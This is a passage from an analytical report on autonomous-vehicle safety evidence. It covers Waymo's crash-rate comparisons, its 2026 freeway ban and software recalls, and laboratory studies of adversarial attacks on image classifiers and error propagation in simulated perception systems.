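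Crash rates depend on where and when a car is driven, as well as on the driver. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Leaving freeways out of the human benchmark and weighting it by area corrects for much of this. Neither step corrects for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so if a taxi fleet does more than its share of night driving, the benchmark understates how often people would crash driving the same hours. Waymo's results also don't apply to freeways or to cities with heavy snow, where it has driven too little for a comparison.

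### Insurance claims and newer cars

Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars have better brakes and safety features regardless of who drives them. Insurance claims can help account for this difference because insurers know the model year of the cars they cover. Claims also don't depend on police reports or the federal file, since people who want compensation have a reason to file them.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to lead two studies comparing insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. The first was published in 2024, and three of its six authors also co-wrote Waymo's crash studies. According to Waymo's summary, the first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and added a benchmark for cars from model years 2018 to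 2021.

| Reduction in claims over 25 million miles | Against all human-driven cars | Against newer human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 92% | 90% |

These figures imply that newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer bodily injury claims than the average car. Car age can therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

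Empty cars could also explain Waymo's lower injury rate. A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, and 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in the IIHS study were empty when they crashed. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Empty seats therefore lower Waymo's injury rate, which is a real benefit if the same trips take place. But Waymo's airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

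Analysts make many such choices, and the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist sets out good practice for them. It calls for matching the definition of a crash, the roads and the areas when comparing automated vehicles with human drivers, and for accounting for differences in reporting. It also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because differences in miles per crash can mislead. For example, going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash and going from 250,000 to 500,000 are both gains of 250,000 miles, but the first cuts the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

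RAVE is on its way to becoming an international standard, and the IIHS researchers also drew on it. But its lead author, Scanlon, co-wrote Waymo's benchmark studies, and Waymo's researchers assessed their own compliance with it. RAVE is therefore more useful as a list of questions for critics to ask than as proof that a study is sound.

### Deaths, software versions and extra traffic

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over 271 million miles. That distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required of a fleet with no deaths. Even if Waymo had been involved in only two fatal crashes, the comparison would be inconclusive. Waymo's count of three serious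 crashes includes any fatal ones, so it can't establish whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Serious injuries are only indirect evidence about deaths, as crashes were in Bishop's proposal.

The record also combines crashes and miles from every software version since the service began, so the average could hide a version that performed badly. Waymo says this is normal practice in safety research, and it relies on separate tests before each release. Most of the evidence is recent, though, since the fleet drove 79% of its miles in the 17 months to June 2026.

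A bad update would show up sooner in injury crashes than in serious crashes, which are much rarer. In a quarter with 51 million miles, Waymo averages about 34 injury crashes. An update that doubled the rate would produce about 68, too many to attribute to chance, while one that raised it by 25% would produce about 43, which could easily be chance. Doubling the rate of serious crashes would raise the quarterly average from about 0.6 to 1.1, an increase that would go unnoticed for a long time.

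A lower crash rate doesn't guarantee fewer crashes in total, because cheap or convenient taxis could increase traffic. Waymo argues that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but the effect depends on which trips its taxis replace. At the current injury rate, 5.6 miles in a Waymo carry the same injury risk as one mile of human driving. Taxis that replace car trips could therefore drive several times as far as those cars and still reduce injuries, but any driving that replaces train journeys adds crashes.

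### Operators without published mileage

Nobody can make these calculations for most other operators. Zoox had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, including 10 serious enough that somebody might have called the police. Those 10 would amount to 5 per million miles if its cars drove 2 million miles in that time, a higher rate than human drivers had, or 1 per million if they drove 10 million, a lower rate than Waymo's. California's disengagement reports gave the mileage of Zoox's test cars in that state, but the federal file covers the whole country and NHTSA doesn't ask for mileage.

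Without mileage, analysts can still compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company in the federal file and acknowledges that the method cannot measure rates. If a type of crash makes up a smaller share for automated cars than for human drivers, its rate has fallen by more than the overall rate, but the overall rate remains unknown. Shares alone can therefore mislead. In Waymo's own figures, front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of its injury crashes and 17% of those in the human benchmark, yet Waymos have 48% fewer of them per mile than human drivers. An analyst without the mileage might wrongly conclude that Waymos are unusually prone to them.

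Companies can ask NHTSA to keep a crash's narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read were partly blacked out, and a few were blacked out entirely. If a company published its mileage but withheld its narratives, analysts could still calculate the rates of crashes that set off an airbag or sent someone to the hospital, because the report form has separate fields for these. But they couldn't exclude scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, or tell which car hit the other.

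In April 2026, IIHS asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. The agency declined, saying its crash-reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It can still demand mileage when it investigates a company. California's new rules require mileage reports, so it may become possible to calculate crash rates for Zoox and other operators there first.

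## Waymo failures that crash statistics left out

When a robotaxi drives through a road work site without hitting anything, there is no crash to report to NHTSA. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered such sites in 2026, and California barred them from its freeways in November.

### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

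The California DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV also noted that Waymo had already accepted restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents in May.

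Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. It also halted driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets, while it evaluated the cars' performance. The cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist on board, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

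On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which for a self-driving car usually means a software update. One addresses cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other addresses cars failing to stay stopped for hand signals at intersections where police direct traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, while the DMV's public statement described only the three near Burlingame. On 28 November, Waymo still had no final fix for the freeway problem and its robotaxis were still off the freeways. The DMV has set no date for lifting the freeway ban.

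### Construction zones in April and May

Waymo had already tried twice to stop its cars from entering construction zones. Its summer recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 earlier cases. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

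On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The April changes may therefore have worked for planned closures without helping the cars interpret a row of cones.

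Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides again and began installing new software on 16 June. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards, and slow down if they might be inside one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Just over four months later, the three cars entered the closure near Burlingame.

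The update didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have made it rarer. Nobody can tell from Waymo's summer filing, which doesn't say how many closures its cars encountered.

### School buses

The school bus problem became public in September 2025, when WXIA-TV in Atlanta aired a video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA said the car stopped at first, then drove across the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation in October.

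Waymo wrote in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. It finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered the fix sufficient and refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

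Cameras on Austin's school buses showed that Waymo's fix was incomplete. The school district had documented 23 illegal passings by January 2026 and told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents including those on 12 and 14 January. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said most of the reported incidents came after the date of the fix. Waymo reported no collisions in its filing.

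Most of the incidents could come after the fix even if it worked, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose Waymos met stopped buses equally often in each of 12 school weeks before a fix and 36 school weeks after it. If the fix had no effect, 75% of the incidents would come after it. If it halved the failure rate, 60% still would. Waymo's fleet also drove about twice as many miles a week in spring 2026 as in autumn 2025, so its cars probably met more buses. To measure the effect of the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

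### Power cuts, floods and police

Other failures became known because they happened in public. Videos on social media showed Waymos stopped at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that cars also appeared to stop in active traffic lanes. A stopped car could block a fire engine without causing a crash.

Under the industry standard for driving automation, a self-driving car that can't complete its trip should reach a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. Without one, a company could arguably count a stop in the middle of an intersection as a minimal risk condition. Such stops may now appear in California's immobilisation reports.

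Floods led to another recall in May 2026. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim fix, Waymo had updated its maps and tightened its weather limits by 20 April. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. The interim fix evidently hadn't been enough, and the suspension prevented further failures only by taking the cars off the road.

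Waymo has already installed an update to address its cars' failure to obey police hand signals, according to a report cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. It is too early to tell whether the update works. California also now lets local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that self-driving cars must stay out of, or leave if already inside, according to the California DMV. This safeguard doesn't depend on the car recognising an emergency. It could keep robotaxis away from a large fire, but a zone would probably take too long to set up to help during a traffic break.

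### The same fault in every car

Waymo estimated in its summer filing that all 3,871 of its freeway-capable cars had the construction-zone defect. A closure can last for hours, and every Waymo that arrives runs the same software and encounters the same cones. Human drivers can also follow one another into a closed lane, but they differ in experience and attention, so a layout that confuses one driver won't necessarily confuse the next.

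As a result, the failures came in clusters. All 13 entries in the filing happened on three days, with one, five and seven cars. Over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the average was 0.34 entries a day. The dispersion factor, which would be near 1 if the entries were independent and equally likely each day, is

[(1² + 5² + 7²) / 0.34 − 13] / 37 ≈ 5.6

The figure is rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time. Even so, treating the entries as independent would make the error bars less than half as wide as they should be. For estimating how often the software fails to handle closures, the 13 entries provide little more information than three independent observations would.

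Shared software also makes repairs faster. In June, Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in two weeks, whereas nobody can correct a bad habit in thousands of human drivers that quickly. But until a repair works, every car that meets the same situation is likely to fail in the same way. A long period without failures may only mean that no car has met such a situation yet.

### How an average hides a rare situation

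Suppose some situation makes up 0.01% of a fleet's miles. Over the 271.3 million driverless miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026, that would be about 27,000 miles. Now suppose that in this situation the cars had injury crashes at 100 times the average human rate, which is 3.77 per million miles on Waymo's benchmark:

27,130 × (100 × 3.77 / 1,000,000) ≈ 10 injury crashes

Adding these crashes to Waymo's actual 183 injury crashes gives 193, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 81%. In a recent quarter, the problem would have added only about two injury crashes, too few to notice. Waymo's cars would have to have an injury crash every 32 miles in the rare situation to cancel the advantage over human drivers.

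Failures that injure nobody don't affect this average. If the cars broke a traffic rule once every 10 miles in the rare situation, there would be about 2,700 violations, but only one per 100,000 miles when spread over all the miles. A parent whose child's bus route often involves that situation would care much more about the rate of one every 10 miles.

Because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, the 82% reduction doesn't show how safe the cars are around road workers there.

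### Acting before anyone is hurt

Waymo described the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents". It also looked for these failures itself. Its safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries the day after the cluster of five, and the company told Quartz (2026) that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving in May and notified regulators. Waymo's injury rate on city streets is low, and a regulator that ignored this could keep people in more dangerous human-driven cars.

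But the absence of injuries in construction zones is weak evidence that the entries were safe. If each of the 11 entries behind the November recall had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of no collisions at all:

(1 − 0.24)^11 ≈ 0.05

That calculation treats the entries as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. A collision could also be severe, because the cars could drive through these zones at speed while people were working on foot. By November, Waymo had made corrections and resumed freeway driving twice, and each time its cars had entered construction zones again. The DMV therefore had good reason to act without waiting for an injury. Its order was narrow and let Waymo keep operating on city streets, where the evidence of safety is strongest.

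To have the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex freeway conditions. Under the zero-failure bound, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that, for example, its cars fail at fewer than one closure in 1,000. The closures would have to be different, because 50 cars passing the same cones provide little more evidence than one. If a car met a new closure every 10,000 freeway miles, this would take about 30 million miles.

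Engineers could stage closures on a test track much faster, but they would have to choose the layouts. After Phoenix, a test built around missed ramp signs might have left out the gaps between cones that the cars drove through in May.

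## Two laboratory experiments that provoke failures on purpose

Unlike staging a lane closure, testing perception software takes only a computer, which can corrupt thousands of inputs and log every mistake that follows. The DR-AIR repository holds data from two experiments of this kind. In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) attacked an image classifier, retrained it on the attacked images and attacked it again. In *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles*, Fenglian Pan and colleagues (2024) put errors into the object detectors of a simulated car and recorded how the errors spread. Fenglian Pan is a different person from Rong Pan, who co-wrote *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*.

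### FGSM, PGD and epsilon

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of colour values and gives each possible label a score. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights to reduce its error, measured by a number called the loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low score. An attacker who can see the weights can keep them fixed and change the picture to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the change in one step. For each colour value, the attacker calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the value by a fixed amount ε (epsilon) in whichever direction raises it:

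x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image and x′ the attacked one. The gradient ∇L holds the slope of the loss for each colour value.

These slopes are accurate only near the original image, so one large step can fail. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. If a step moves a colour value more than ε from its original value, PGD brings it back to the limit, as *Game Theory for Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021) explains. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports that PGD often produces stronger attacks than FGSM because it searches more of the images within that limit.

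In both attacks, ε is the most that any colour value can change. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 allows changes that most people would hardly notice, while an ε of 0.5 would let an attacker turn any picture into a plain grey square. A very small ε is usually enough to fool an unprotected classifier. In *REGroup* (2020), PGD with an ε of about 0.016 (4 on the 0-to-255 scale of image files) succeeded on 9,243 of 10,000 images. The classifier had labelled 92% of them correctly before the attack.

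### Rounds of attack and retraining

Those images came from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Faddi and colleagues used the same collection. According to Zheng and colleagues, Faddi's team trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on 50,000 of the pictures until it reached about 70% accuracy. They kept the other 10,000 for attacks.

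In each of about 30 rounds, they made 5,000 attacked images, some with FGSM and the rest with PGD, choosing ε at random between 0 and 1. They mixed these with clean images, counted the classifier's mistakes on the mixture, and then retrained it on the same mixture. *Application of reliability and resilience models to machine learning* (Faddi, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, describes the procedure as a game in which the attacks maximise the number of failures and the retraining minimises it.

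Accuracy dropped at first, then recovered and improved as the retraining went on. To describe this, Faddi and colleagues used a resilience model, in which accuracy in one round equals accuracy in the previous round plus a change:

r(t) = r(t − 1) + Δr(t)

They estimated the change with a regression on conditions in the round, such as ε and the mix of attacks. The best version included interactions, which let the effect of one condition depend on another. For example, raising ε might lower accuracy by five points when most attacks use PGD, but by only two when most use FGSM.

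### A growth model with covariates

The growth curves that statisticians fitted to California's disengagements depend only on time. Faddi and colleagues added covariates, which are recorded conditions that may explain why some rounds produced more failures than others. The model starts with a total of ω failures waiting to be found. In round t, each one that hasn't yet turned up does so with probability

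1 − (1 − h(t))^g(t)

where h(t) is a baseline probability that depends only on the round. The exponent g(t) brings in the covariates:

g(t) = e^(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + …)

Each x is a covariate, such as ε, and each β is a weight that the analyst estimates from the data. If all the weights are zero, g(t) is 1 and the covariates have no effect.

Suppose ω is 1,000 and the baseline probability is 10% in every round. If g(t) stays at 1, the model predicts 100 failures in the first round and 90 in the second, which is 10% of the 900 that remain. If stronger attacks raise g(t) to 2 in the second round, the probability for that round rises to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and the model predicts 171 failures instead of 90.

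The researchers tried six shapes for the baseline and selected covariates for each by adding them one at a time. They fitted the models to 90% of the data and predicted the other 10%, which would be only three rounds in a run of 30. Models with covariates described the misclassifications more accurately than models without them.

That result is less useful for forecasting than it sounds, because predicting the number of mistakes in a round requires knowing the round's covariates. An experimenter sets ε and the mix of attacks, but a company can't know next month's ε in advance. Some of the covariates also depend on the mistakes themselves. Zheng and colleagues list the F1 score among the recorded variables and say they treated every variable except the response as a covariate. The F1 score is a measure of accuracy that can be calculated only after checking the classifier's answers in that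 round. If the selection procedure kept the F1 score, the model predicted the number of mistakes partly from a score that depends on them.

The fixed total, ω, is also hard to interpret. Rong Pan and colleagues treat retraining as equivalent to a repair, but retraining changes weights throughout the network and can make correct answers wrong. The attacker also makes new images for the new weights. The classifier could get a picture of a frog wrong in round 3, right in round 4 and wrong again in round 5, so ω makes the curve fit but isn't a count of anything in the classifier.

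### What the failure count includes

A second dataset from the experiment records the "time" of each failure as the misclassified image's position in a list. Suppose a classifier gets three of ten images wrong, at positions 2, 5 and 9. Shuffling the list could move the mistakes to positions 1, 2 and 3. A growth model fitted to the shuffled list would then show a system that quickly became reliable, although the classifier hadn't changed.

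Position is a reasonable measure of exposure if the images come in random order, since it equals the number of images processed, but it can't show a trend within a round. The counts per round are a better record of growth because the classifier changes between rounds.

These counts also include mistakes that the attacks didn't cause. At 70% accuracy, the classifier would get about 1,500 of 5,000 clean images wrong. Attack researchers often avoid this problem by excluding images that the model already gets wrong. *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models*, for example, calculates its attack success rate only from images that the model first classified correctly. If an attack on those 5,000 images raised the number of mistakes from 1,500 to 4,300 without correcting any, the failure count would be 4,300, but the attack success rate would be 2,800 out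 of 3,500, or 80%.

Some of the fall in failures may have come from better recognition of clean images. The classifier's 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was well below the 92% in *REGroup*, so it had room to improve, and each round of retraining trained it further. Retraining a second classifier for the same number of rounds on clean images only would show how much of the fall came from this extra training.

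The range of ε causes a more serious problem. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) reports how the accuracy of a standard classifier on CIFAR-10 falls under FGSM:

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.5% |
| 0.02 | 25.8% |
| 0.05 | 16.6% |
| 0.10 | 11.9% |
| 0.20 | 10.1% |

With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. This classifier was doing no better than that by an ε of 0.20, and four fifths of the range from 0 to 1 lies above 0.20. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which established training on PGD images as a defence, used an ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.03 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. If Faddi and colleagues used the 0-to-1 scale, about 97% of their range was above 0.03.

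At the top of the range, where ε is 1, an FGSM attack destroys the picture. It adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from every colour value, and the program then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, so every value becomes either 0 or 1, whatever it was before. A person couldn't name the object either, so it makes little sense to count a wrong label as a failure of the classifier.

A correct label on an attacked image may also fail to show that the classifier recognised the object. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the loss, so the pattern of changes carries information about that label. With enough retraining, a classifier can learn to recognise the pattern and ignore the picture. Its accuracy on attacked images would then recover without it getting any better at recognising objects.

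### Whether retraining protects against other attacks

The 2017 paper reports a similar result for a classifier trained on FGSM images alone. The classifier correctly labelled 95% of FGSM images and 90% of clean ones, but its accuracy against PGD was zero. An engineer who tested it only with FGSM would have concluded that the retraining had worked almost perfectly.

Faddi and colleagues used both attacks, so they did test for this weakness. But both attacks follow the gradient under the same kind of limit, and every stage of retraining included both. Faddi's thesis carefully describes the result as recovery from "known adversarial attacks". The researchers also used all 60,000 images in either the initial training or the attacks, so later rounds probably tested the classifier on altered copies of images it had already trained on.

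Failed attacks are generally weak evidence of safety because a better attack may succeed. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that testing with attacks gives an upper bound on robustness, since a successful attack proves a weakness but failed attacks can't rule out others. A lower bound requires formal verification, which proves that no change to an image within a given limit can alter its label.

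Many published defences have failed for this reason. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and defeated six completely and one partly. Several had only made the gradient useless to the attacker, and the classifier was still easy to fool in other ways. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though their inventors had tried to test them with attacks designed specifically against them.

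Training on PGD images was one of the two defences that survived in 2018, so the method behind Faddi and colleagues' recovery is sound, but its protection is far from complete. The 2017 paper's best classifier kept 46% accuracy under PGD with an ε of 8. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% at the same ε against a stronger set of attacks, when the best classifiers were almost perfect on clean CIFAR-10 images. A perfect score on this benchmark would be a bad sign, because even changes this small sometimes turn a picture into something that no longer matches its label. For this reason, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would get only about 90% right.

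Researchers still test new defences against short lists of familiar attacks. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* aims to protect image classifiers against four: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that alters the label) and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Four attacks make a broader test than two, but a falling failure count would be much more convincing if the test included an attack and a set of pictures that were not used in the retraining.

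### Errors injected into a simulated car

Rain, fog and worn sensors also degrade a car's inputs, but without an attacker choosing the most harmful change. Wang and colleagues call resistance to such damage "corruption robustness", as opposed to "adversarial robustness". Fenglian Pan and colleagues simulated this damage to find out how an error in one part of a car's perception software leads to errors in another.

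The simulated car has two detection modules that run in parallel. One finds objects in camera images (2-D detection), and the other finds them in measurements from a lidar, which scans the surroundings with a laser (3-D detection). A third module, for localisation, combines their results to work out where each object is on the road. It can fail through a fault of its own or because the detectors passed it bad information.

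Zheng and colleagues describe seven 20-second scenarios. In four, the weather stayed clear, snowy, rainy or foggy, and the researchers injected errors with a fixed probability throughout. The other three represented intermittent snow, rain and fog, and the researchers injected errors only in the last 10 seconds. The log gives the time of every missed detection in either detector and of every localisation error.

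The team repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 200-second runs, in Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*. They based the injection probabilities on published tests of detectors in bad weather. The last column below is the product of the two probabilities, which is the chance that both detectors receive an error at the same moment if the injections are independent.

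| Weather | 2-D detection | 3-D detection | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snow | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Rain | 55% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Fog | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The model assumes that, once the weather is known, an error in one detector doesn't make an error in the other more or less likely. But real fog is patchy, and a dense patch can blind the camera and the lidar together. In the worst case, both would fail together 60% of the time in fog. A car has two detectors so that one can cover for the other, and the simulation may overstate how well this backup works.

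### A failure in one module raises the rate in the next

Instead of a Poisson model, Fenglian Pan's team used one from the family of Hawkes processes, in which one event can trigger others. The localisation error rate at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tⱼ))

where λ₀ is the module's own error rate and the sum covers every detector error before t, each at its own time tⱼ. A detector error raises the localisation rate by αβ at once, and the increase then fades at a speed set by β. Over time, each detector error causes α extra localisation errors on average. Each detector has its own α and β, and an α of zero means that its errors don't spread.

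To test their fitting method, Pan and colleagues generated artificial data with a λ₀ of 0.5 errors per unit of time. Each of two detectors made 0.2 errors per unit of time, and α and β were both 0.3. A detector error then raises the localisation rate by 0.09, and the increase halves every 2.3 units. In the long run, the localisation rate is

0.5 + (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.62

so about 19% of localisation errors come from the detectors.

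The log doesn't record which errors these are. The model can only give a probability for each one, by comparing the two parts of the rate at that moment. Suppose a localisation error happens one unit after a detector error, with no others nearby. The detector error then contributes 0.09 × e^(−0.3), or 0.067, of the total rate of 0.567. The chance that it caused the localisation error is 0.067 / 0.567, or about 12%.

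The fitting method starts with a guess at λ₀, α and β, calculates these probabilities for every error, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the values settle. Across 100 artificial records of 5,000 time units, the average estimates were within 5% of the true values. This confirms that the method works on data that follow the model, but doesn't test whether real detectors follow it.

The calculation becomes slow for long records because it compares each localisation error with every earlier detector error. The 2026 paper speeds it up by cutting the record into windows and looking for each error's cause only within its own window. Windows of 50 time units were about as accurate as using the whole record. With windows of 10, the estimate of λ₀ rose to 0.533 and the estimates of α fell to about 0.25, because many causes and their effects were in different windows. The method therefore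 attributed some errors caused by the detectors to the localisation module. A company that saves its logs only as short clips could easily make the same mistake and repair the wrong component.

Two of the other assumptions look doubtful. The model keeps each module's own error rate constant, which the team justifies by saying that safety standards require consistent performance, but a standard doesn't guarantee that software will meet it. The model also lets a module's errors trigger errors only in the next module, not in the same one. At 20 measurements a second, a detector that misses a pedestrian once will often miss the same pedestrian in the next few frames, so real errors would probably come in bursts even if nothing upstream went wrong.

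### How much prediction improved

In the 2024 experiment, the triggering model predicted the number of errors with a lower mean absolute error (the average gap between predicted and actual counts) than Poisson models with constant or changing rates. The clearest published figures for the size of the improvement come from the team's earlier, simpler experiment, *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It used only a camera and an object detector, with three kinds of spoiled image. The models learned from the first nine units of time and predicted the number of missed detections in the tenth.

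| Injected fault | Reduction in prediction error compared with a Poisson model |
|---|---|
| Distorted images, as from raindrops on the lens | 15.3% |
| Noisy images, from a worn sensor | 53.5% |
| Damaged images, from a worn sensor | 34.2% |

Damaged images caused the most missed detections and distorted images the fewest, but the improvement was largest for noisy images. The benefit of the triggering model therefore doesn't simply grow with the number of errors.

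The 2026 experiment suggests that the model helps in intermittent weather, where it predicted localisation errors clearly better than the Poisson models did. In steady weather, it did about as well as they did, because a steady stream of detector errors produces a steady stream of localisation errors, which a single rate describes well enough.

But the intermittent test was very hard on the simpler models. The team injected errors from 50 to 100 seconds and from 150 to 200 seconds. They fitted the models to the first 180 seconds and predicted the last 20. Injection was therefore on for 80 of the 180 seconds used for fitting, and for all of the 20 seconds to be predicted. If localisation failed once a second during injection and never otherwise, a constant-rate model would predict

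(80 / 180) × 20 ≈ 9 errors

when there would be 20. A Poisson model with the weather as a covariate, like those Faddi and colleagues used for attacks, would get this right without any theory of how errors spread. The comparison shows that information about conditions upstream improves predictions. To show that the triggering model makes the best use of it, the team would have to beat a model that knows the weather.

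The triggering model has one practical advantage over such a rival. Detector errors directly reflect whatever makes a camera fail, including causes that a weather label misses, such as mud or low sun on a clear day. These errors are harder to record on a real road than in a simulator. A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can log each one that a detector misses. A real car that misses a pedestrian usually has no record of the miss unless another sensor picked the pedestrian up. Fenglian Pan and colleagues name real-world data as the next step, and recording the errors will probably be the hardest part of it.

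The experiment also does not follow errors beyond localisation. A wrong position matters if it makes the car plan a bad path or brake too late, but some localisation errors will last a fraction of a second and not affect how the car drives. *Predicting Error Propagation in Autonomous Ground Vehicle Subsystems*, a separate simulation study, notes that few researchers have followed errors through the whole chain from sensors to vehicle control.

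### Adaptation and propagation

In both experiments, failures depend on earlier events, which violates the independence assumption behind an ordinary Poisson interval. Each new version of the image classifier is trained on the attacks from earlier rounds, so the mistakes in round 10 depend on the attacks in the previous nine. In the simulated car, the software stays the same, but one component's failures depend on what happened in another seconds earlier.

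A propagation record helps an engineer decide which component to repair. With the artificial data above, perfect detectors would remove only 19% of localisation errors, so it would make more sense to work on the localisation module. If each detector error caused two localisation errors on average instead of 0.3, the detectors would account for 0.8 of a total rate of 1.3, or 62%, and it would make more sense to improve them first. Faddi and colleagues' record can't guide this choice because it covers a single component, but it can show whether a repair to that component still works when the same attacks are repeated.

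Neither analysis was possible with California's disengagement reports, because they left out the software version and usually named only one cause for each event. When a company reported that its car had wrongly predicted another driver's path, the original fault could have been that a detector missed the other car for half a second.

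## From attack results to a failure rate in ordinary use

Researchers can make an image classifier fail thousands of times in an afternoon, but people who plan to use it want to know how often it will fail on ordinary pictures. Makers of electronic components run accelerated tests in ovens and can use the Arrhenius equation, a law of chemistry, to convert the results to a failure rate in normal use.

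### How engineers convert oven tests

Many electronic failures come from slow chemical reactions, which heat speeds up. If a component fails after t hours in the oven, it would fail after AF × t hours in normal use. The acceleration factor AF comes from the Arrhenius equation:

AF = e^((E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the oven temperature, both in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The activation energy, E, determines how strongly the reaction responds to heat.

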